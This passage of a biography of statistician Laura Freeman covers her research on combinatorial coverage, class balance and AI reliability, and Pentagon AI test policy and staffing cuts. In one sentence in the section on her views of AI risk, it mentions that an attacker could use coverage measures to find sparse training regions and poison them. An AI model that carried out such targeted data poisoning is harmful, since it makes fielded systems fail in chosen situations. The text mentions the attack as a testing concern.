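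*ATTL* (Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up that Freeman co-wrote, gives the counts behind this result. The researchers described each image by 12 measures of color and brightness, each divided into three ranges. Pairing each range with "plane" or "no plane" gives 72 possible pairs. The northern images contained 67 of them and the southern images 60. Eight of the 67 northern pairs were missing from the south (12%), while one of the 60 southern pairs was missing from the north (2%). The share of missing pairs therefore correctly indicated which direction of transfer would cause trouble.

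The southern model's accuracy fell from 98% in the south to 92.2% in the north, but the missing pairs can explain little of that drop. Fewer than 100 northern images, under 1% of the total, contained a missing pair. Even if the model had misclassified all of them, they would account for less than one of the about six points lost. The missing pairs were probably a sign of wider differences between the two regions, though a single comparison of two regions can't show how reliable such a sign is.

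Ahamed and colleagues then added northern images to the southern training data. They chose images containing combinations of three to five values that the southern data lacked, and compared the results with those from adding the same number of randomly chosen northern images. Each figure below is the average of three training runs.

| Northern images added | Accuracy, chosen by coverage | Accuracy, chosen at random |
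|---|---|---|
| 150 | 94.22% | 94.12% |
| 240 | 95.14% | 94.41% |
| 395 | 96.47% | 94.90% |
| 758 | 96.49% | 95.36% |
| 879 | 97.08% | 96.15% |

The model did better when trained on 395 images chosen by coverage than on 879 random ones. But the comparison is not quite fair, as Ahamed and colleagues acknowledge. They removed each model's training images from its test set, so the models trained on images chosen by coverage were not tested on those images, which were probably harder, while the other models were tested on most of them. By a rough calculation, this would explain the whole advantage at 395 images if the model trained on random images misclassified nearly half of the harder ones. That is a high error rate, so choosing by coverage probably did help, but by less than the difference in the table.

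Critics of earlier coverage measures had objected that most possible combinations never occur naturally. The set difference measure largely avoids this problem because it counts only combinations that occur in a real data set. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) answered these critics in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* and extended the method to handwritten digits. They used coverage to pick difficult test sets and to pick training sets that made models more robust. They also noted that the method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it suits people who supply data for a model but have no rights to the model itself.

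In slides that share the 2022 paper's title, Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) describe a designed experiment to help choose which conditions to count. The experiment used RarePlanes, a collection of satellite images of aircraft. They left some values of a condition out of the training data and tested whether this affected performance. It did for biome (the type of natural region) and hour of day, with p-values below 0.003 on all three measures of performance. The evidence for image resolution was weaker, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.03. Season gave mixed results, and the angle of the satellite's view showed no significant effect. With 15 comparisons, one or two p-values near 0.03 could easily be due to chance, but those for biome and hour are too low for that to be likely.

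The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where two of the 2021 paper's authors worked, introduced such measures as research tools and left the question of which are useful for assurance to later research (NIST, 2021). The RarePlanes results are a step toward an answer, at least for images with well-recorded conditions. An agent that takes instructions in ordinary language is a harder case, because there is no short list of input conditions to count.

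### Class balance as a designed experiment

Coverage records whether a combination appears in the data, but how often it appears can matter too. In *Investigating the Robustness of Artificial Intelligent Algorithms with Mixture Experiments* (2020), Lian, Freeman and colleagues studied what happens when some classes are much rarer than others in the training data. They published the work in a journal in 2021.

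The researchers borrowed a design that engineers use for blends such as fuels or alloys, where raising one ingredient's share lowers another's. Here the ingredients were three classes of gene pairs. The researchers tried seven mixtures, ranging from equal shares to 98% of one class, with two algorithms and two data sets. This made 28 runs, and they repeated each run three times. The algorithms were a convolutional neural network, often used for images, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The test data had equal shares of the classes, the same shares as the training data, or roughly the reverse.

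They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that an algorithm ranks a random member of a class above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the neural network on one of the data sets, with equal classes in the test, the fitted equation is

$$\text{mean AUC} = 0.440x_1+0.546x_2+0.860x_3+0.599x_1x_2+0.647x_1x_3+0.551x_2x_3,$$

where $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the classes' shares of the training data. The positive coefficients on the products reward mixing. Equal shares give a predicted AUC of 0.81, while 98% of class 1 gives 0.46.

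Lian and colleagues concluded that balanced training data generally worked best and suggested choosing balanced training sets over random ones. But the same equation gives 0.86 for training data that are 98% class 3, which is better than the balanced mixture. Balance is still a sensible default when nobody knows which class carries the most information.

The comparison of algorithms is less reliable. XGBoost's mean AUC was 0.11 to 0.14 higher than the network's, but the network received a full matrix for each gene pair and XGBoost received a summary of it, so the inputs could explain some of the difference. The paper also concludes that the choice of algorithm may not significantly affect how evenly accuracy is spread across the classes. Its results for the reversed test data contradict this, since XGBoost's accuracy was less evenly spread (p = 0.003).

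### Reliability over time

*Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) applied the reliability methods of Freeman's early career to how long an AI system will run before it fails, which accuracy on a test set does not show. Miles driven can stand in for time with a self-driving car, while the number of runs may be more suitable for an algorithm. Reliability is defined under stated conditions, and for AI these include the training data, since an object missing from those data is outside the conditions the system was built for.

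Ordinary software reliability models assume that testers find and fix faults, so reliability approaches 1 as testing goes on. Hong and colleagues doubt that this holds for AI, because some errors may be built into the algorithm and the system's surroundings keep changing. One remedy, from a 1990 paper by Bastani and Chen, is to model two streams of failures, one that declines as testing continues and one that stays constant.

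Their own framework separates the events that can cause trouble from the system's ability to withstand them:

$$\lambda(t)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lambda_j[t;\mathbf{x}(t)]\;p_j(\mathbf{z}).$$

Here $\lambda(t)$ is the overall failure rate. Events of type $j$, such as bad sensor data or an attack, arrive at a rate $\lambda_j$ that depends on outside conditions $\mathbf{x}(t)$. The probability that such an event causes a failure, $p_j$, depends on system properties $\mathbf{z}$, such as the ability to recognize unfamiliar inputs. Developers can try to reduce $p_j$, even though they usually can't prevent fog or attacks.

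The main worked example uses self-driving cars tested in California from December 2017 to November 2019. A failure was a disengagement, when the system or the backup driver decided that the driver should take over. An earlier analysis by Jie Min and colleagues had adjusted for miles driven and found that the disengagement rate fell over time for Waymo, Cruise and Pony.ai but stayed at just over 0.5 per 1,000 miles for Zoox. The falling rates suggest improvement, but the model adjusts only for distance, so a company would also appear to improve if it moved its tests to easier roads or told its drivers to take over less readily.

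Hong and colleagues also looked at 126 reports in the AI Incident Database, which collects news stories. They linked 72 of the incidents to reliability, and 29 of those involved deaths or injuries. These figures show that failures can do serious harm, but not how often AI systems fail, because news outlets choose what to report and nobody counts the uses that went well.

Hong and colleagues noted that little reliability data was public because companies treat it as sensitive. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) presents a shared repository to address that shortage.

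### Test harnesses and work since 2023

Freeman's more recent work is on fitting these methods into how the Pentagon buys and updates systems. She wrote a paper with Tyler Cody and Peter Beling on test harnesses for learning systems. In his slides, Cody describes a harness as a way to coordinate continuous testing with continuous re-engineering of a machine-learning component. The harness ties the component to the larger system and its operating environment, so that testers don't judge it in isolation. He also calls for more research to develop standard designs, so the harness was still a concept.

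A second problem is that the government usually tests AI that someone else has built. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, including Freeman, 2024) argues that this separation between developer and tester makes many methods from AI research inadequate for military purchases. Multi-fidelity testing combines cheap, simplified tests with expensive, realistic ones, much as proposed in the satellite framework. Freeman also co-wrote a review of the uses of combinatorial coverage throughout the life of a machine-learning system (Chandrasekaran, Lanus and colleagues, 2024).

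She also led a project on digital methods for testing AI, autonomous systems and systems that keep evolving. DOT&E sponsored it through the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, which published Freeman and Kerr's 2024 report, *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems*. According to her 2023 slides, the digital work aims to convert existing processes, such as test plans, to digital form and to develop new test methods that digital tools make possible.

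### Her views on AI risk

In her public work, Freeman treats AI risk mainly as a question of when people can rely on a particular system. Lanus, Lee and Freeman ask in their slides, "Can we tell operators when to trust the model?" Their example of misplaced trust is a classifier that seemed to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to detect snow, because its training data had too few huskies in snow. They also warn that an attacker might use coverage measures to find regions where the training data is sparse and poison them, making the model fail in chosen situations. Freeman has made no known public statement about advanced AI escaping human control.

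The slides also describe a hypothetical commander who has a model trained in the desert and a mission in the Arctic. The commander uses the model if its training data cover the new conditions well enough, or another model if that one has better coverage. Where gaps remain, the system should alert people to oversee it, and developers should collect or create the missing data and retrain the model.

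In the abstract for the talk, Freeman called coverage a "defensible basis" for selecting training and test data. Coverage also partly addresses the worry about approval, because measuring it can give a reason not to use a model. But the slides don't include a threshold for adequate coverage. Unless someone sets one before seeing the results, a commander who wants to use the model can still decide that its coverage is adequate.

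## Institute leadership, return to the Pentagon and professional roles

Freeman returned to Virginia Tech in 2019 as associate director of the Intelligent Systems Lab, part of the university's Hume Center for National Security and Technology. She later told Virginia Tech that hearing about plans for a new national security institute had encouraged her to leave IDA. The Hume Center made her director of the lab in 2020. The following year the university launched the National Security Institute, which absorbed the center, and Freeman became director of the institute's Intelligent Systems Division.

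In June 2022 Virginia Tech announced that she would be the institute's first deputy director, assisting its executive director, Eric Paterson. She kept her faculty post in statistics and her job as an assistant dean for research in the College of Science.

### The Intelligent Systems Division and its funding

The division does applied research on whether complex systems, including those that use AI, work reliably where a failure would matter. An October 2025 job advertisement, Virginia Tech's *Director, Intelligent Systems Division*, lists groups for AI test and assurance, systems resilience, and systems design and architecture. It allots 40% of the director's time to management, 30% to leading research and 30% to developing new research programs, including writing proposals and dealing with sponsors. A 2026 advertisement for research faculty, Virginia Tech's *Research Assistant Professor,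 Research Associate Professor or Research Professor*, adds data and decision systems to the division's specialties.

Freeman's January 2022 CV, Virginia Tech's *Laura J. Freeman* (2022), shows who paid for her work there. She was then principal investigator on active projects worth $10.6 million, or $14.8 million with those she led jointly. These are the largest projects on her list since 2019:

| Project | Years | Amount | Freeman's role |
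|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Military College Cyber Institute | 2020–2023 | $4.3 million | Lead |
| National incident management system, for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency | 2019–2020 | $3.5 million | Lead |
| Five projects for the Acquisition Innovation Research Center | 2020–2023 | $2.75 million | Lead on four |
| Threat Beacon, for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency | 2019–2020 | $2.5 million | Lead |
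| Raytheon cyber fellowships | 2020–2021 | $2.4 million | Joint lead |
| Defense Department cyber scholarships and teaching capacity | 2020–2022 | $1.76 million | Lead on some |
| Raytheon program to develop workers with security clearances | 2019–2022 | $918,000 | Joint lead |
| Test and evaluation research for Project Maven | 2019–2022 | $750,000 | Lead |
| AI model certification, with Carnegie Mellon University | 2021–2022 | $631,000 | Lead |

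The Virginia Tech projects on the list total about $23.3 million. Roughly $9.8 million of that went to education and workforce programs, mostly in cybersecurity. Projects whose titles mention testing, certifying or measuring AI or autonomous systems account for only about $1.9 million. Titles are a rough guide, since work on managing test data can also help people who test AI, but AI assurance accounted for a small share of the money she managed.

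Project Maven is the Pentagon program that began in 2017 by using AI to analyze drone video. Besides leading the test research, Freeman joined Maven's Academic Innovation Council in 2019. The CV gives no details of either role, so it does not show which Maven systems she studied or whether the program adopted her methods.

The Acquisition Innovation Research Center, which the Defense Department funds, studies how the department buys and develops systems. Freeman sat on its executive team in 2022, and it later managed her research for DOT&E. In slides dated November 12, 2024, she described eight projects on testing AI under that sponsorship. One developed a scoring method that penalizes some mistakes more than others. For example, a model would lose less credit for confusing two kinds of truck than for mistaking a truck for an ambulance, if the second error matters more to the operator.

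Another project dealt with electronic warfare systems that use AI. There are too many possible signals to test them all, so the team recommended choosing each trial based on earlier results instead of fixing the whole plan at the start. The slides also list "Early 1900s classical design of experiments" among the features of current testing that need to change. Freeman had spent much of the previous decade persuading testers to use designed experiments at all. An adaptive design can get more information from the same number of trials, but testers have to decide in advance how they will choose trials and when they will stop. Otherwise, they can't state the risk of a wrong conclusion as simply as they can with a fixed design.

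### Her present position

Some biographies still list Freeman's old titles. The Commonwealth Cyber Initiative, a Virginia research network led by Virginia Tech, calls her deputy director of the Virginia Tech National Security Institute and director of the Intelligent Systems Lab. But the institute says she "previously served" as division director, and the university advertised that job on October 10, 2025. On an undated page, the institute lists Stephen Adams as the division's interim co-director and Erin Lanus, who worked with Freeman on combinatorial coverage, as interim associate director.

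In March 2026 the International Test and Evaluation Association (ITEA) listed Freeman as a research professor of statistics, deputy director of the institute and assistant dean for research. These are her most recent known positions.

### Adviser on test policy

By November 2024 Freeman was also working at DOT&E on a rotational assignment as senior advisor for strategy and policy. She had held a different advisory post there while at IDA. On November 21 she and the office's director, Douglas Schmidt, presented its forthcoming policy at an event for the Defense Acquisition University, recorded as DAU's *DOT&E OT&E/LFT&E Instruction Overview* (2024). Schmidt approved the policy, which took effect on December 9. Her slides from earlier that month list support for introducing the new rules among her research team's next steps. The presentation and slides are evidence that she helped explain and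 promote the policy, but not that she wrote it.

She was therefore advising DOT&E while leading research that it paid for. The Systems Engineering Research Center, the university network that ran the research review where she showed the slides, describes her as its point person for work with the office. This arrangement can bring new methods into practice quickly. But if DOT&E adopts a method from her group, that is weaker evidence of the method's merits than adoption by an office with no such ties would be.

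The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets the rules for operational tests and for live fire tests, which examine how well a system survives attack and how much damage its weapons do. It requires test planning to start alongside the program's strategy for buying the system. Planners must consider the time needed to fix the faults that testing finds and check the fixes before the program moves on.

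Under the instruction, testers must also use as much relevant data as possible from earlier trials by contractors and engineers. They need a formal process for judging whether such data is good enough to count toward an operational evaluation. Each program's test strategy must identify the data needed for each upcoming decision. A dedicated operational test must then settle whatever the earlier trials did not. Trained operators use equipment representative of what the military will field, under realistic conditions that include cyberattacks and jamming where relevant.

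These rules address the late discovery of faults that DOT&E's surveys had recorded while Freeman was at IDA. The scoring process matters because of the risk that programs will treat the earlier trials as a substitute for the final test.

The services had to change their own rules to match. The Department of the Air Force's *Administrative Changes to DODI 5000.89_DAFI 99-103, Capabilities-Based Test and Evaluation*, dated February 28, 2025, recorded that the new instruction had replaced all earlier department policy on operational and live fire testing.

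### What the AI manual requires

DOT&E issued five manuals with the instruction. The one on AI is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), and its most important requirement concerns who gets to see the test data. It distinguishes four data sets:

- Developers use training data to fit the model.
- They use validation data to check its learning and adjust its settings.
- Developers and testers share a test set, so that both measure the finished model in the same way.
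- Testers keep an independent test set to themselves. It has no examples in common with the other three.

The independent set has to represent real operations and include both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. For a model that finds vehicles in aerial images, it might combine new pictures of the deserts that appear in the training data with pictures of snow. Developers who can see the test data can tune a model to it, deliberately or not, and withholding the set helps prevent this. The protection weakens if testers use the same set repeatedly and report the results, because developers can learn from the scores. The manual provides for the set to grow over time, which helps if the new data are also kept secret.

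Operational testers must also define what makes a test adequate. The manual's examples include measures of "the presence or absence of feature interactions in a dataset" compared with the operational environment. These measures closely resemble the combinatorial coverage that Freeman and Lanus had been developing since 2021, and the manual also lists combinatorial testing among the advanced methods that testing should draw on. The resemblance doesn't show who proposed the wording, since researchers elsewhere had worked on combinatorial testing for years.

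The manual sets no minimum coverage or accuracy. The people planning each test, who know what the system is for, choose those numbers. That is sensible for rules that cover everything from maintenance software to weapons, but planners could set weak standards, so whether the numbers are strict enough depends heavily on who reviews the plan.

Other requirements extend testing beyond the model. Testers must assess whether users can predict what the system will do and recognize when it is behaving unexpectedly. Live fire testing must include attacks on the AI, such as poisoned data and inputs meant to deceive it. Program managers must give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, and decide what will trigger new tests after the system enters service. Testers must also support monitoring that can detect when incoming data no longer resemble the training data.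 In their 2021 satellite framework, Freeman and her co-authors had called for testing to continue into operation.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature, though its guidance for planners still includes accounting for hallucinations, a fault usually associated with generative AI. The exclusion reflects the state of the methods, but it leaves testers without guidance on the systems for which they need it most. The manual might not cover agents that learn by trial and error at all, such as the cooperating satellites in the 2021 framework.

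In a poster abstract for a March 2026 ITEA forum, Misty Blowers of the company Datalytica noted that the Pentagon was rapidly adopting commercial generative models whose developers restrict access to them. She proposed testing such models only through their observable behavior. The manual's procedures depend on testers being able to examine training data and model specifications, so removing the exclusion for generative AI would not make them workable for these products.

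### Cuts to the test office

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, about half its previous staff of 94. In his memo, he described some of the office's work as redundant and not required by law, and estimated that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

The order left the new test rules in place, and the services' own test agencies carry out most of the testing. But for programs on its oversight list, DOT&E reviews the agencies' plans and approves any exceptions to the AI manual. With fewer people, it has to review fewer programs, review them less closely or take longer. This matters more than usual for AI because the manual leaves the standards to individual plans.

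The Pentagon office that oversees developmental testing also issued guidance on testing AI, publishing the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025. Such a guidebook can help engineers find problems early, but it does not replace an independent check with typical users.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) announced that the office and its partners would "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals to support Hegseth's plan for faster acquisition. Carroll Quade, performing the duties of director, wrote that the office still favored designed experiments and rigorous statistical analysis. He also wanted to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the traditional separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing.

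Freeman had long supported closer links between those stages, and in her 2024 slides she criticized testing in separate "silos". But the instruction she presented still requires a dedicated operational test for questions that the earlier stages leave open. If the overhaul weakens that requirement, programs could enter service with faults that only testing with typical users under realistic conditions would have revealed.

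DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, whose latest entry was dated April 8, 2026, listed no replacement for DoD Instruction 5000.98. Freeman's assignment at DOT&E had probably ended by then. Her ITEA biography from March mentions her 2018 advisory post but not the later one, and ITEA used her Virginia Tech titles when listing her as a speaker on a panel that month about changes in testing. DOT&E's technical director, Daria Stafford, was due to moderate the panel.

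### Societies, a workshop and a journal

Freeman also served the American Statistical Association's Section on Statistics in Defense and National Security as program chair in 2014, secretary and treasurer from 2015 to 2017, and chair in 2017.

She was a founding organizer of DATAWorks, the Defense and Aerospace Test and Analysis Workshop, where government agencies share statistical methods and train staff. It apparently grew out of the Science of Test Workshop, which she co-founded in 2016. IDA provided $200,000 for the work between 2015 and 2018.

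One of her teaching projects, an online course in probability and statistics for the Defense Acquisition University, may have reached more testers than either. Her CV lists the course, which has been compulsory since 2014 for everyone certified in test and evaluation.

Freeman was editor-in-chief of *The ITEA Journal of Test and Evaluation* from 2020 to 2024, according to ITEA. Her CV gives 2019 as the start date, possibly because she accepted the post that year and began producing issues the next. During her tenure the journal moved online and began offering authors optional peer review.

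She won an early-career achievement award in 2013 and a best paper award in 2014, and ITEA gave her its Cross Award and a publication award in 2019. She has since become a fellow of ITEA and of the American Statistical Association, which elected her in 2025.
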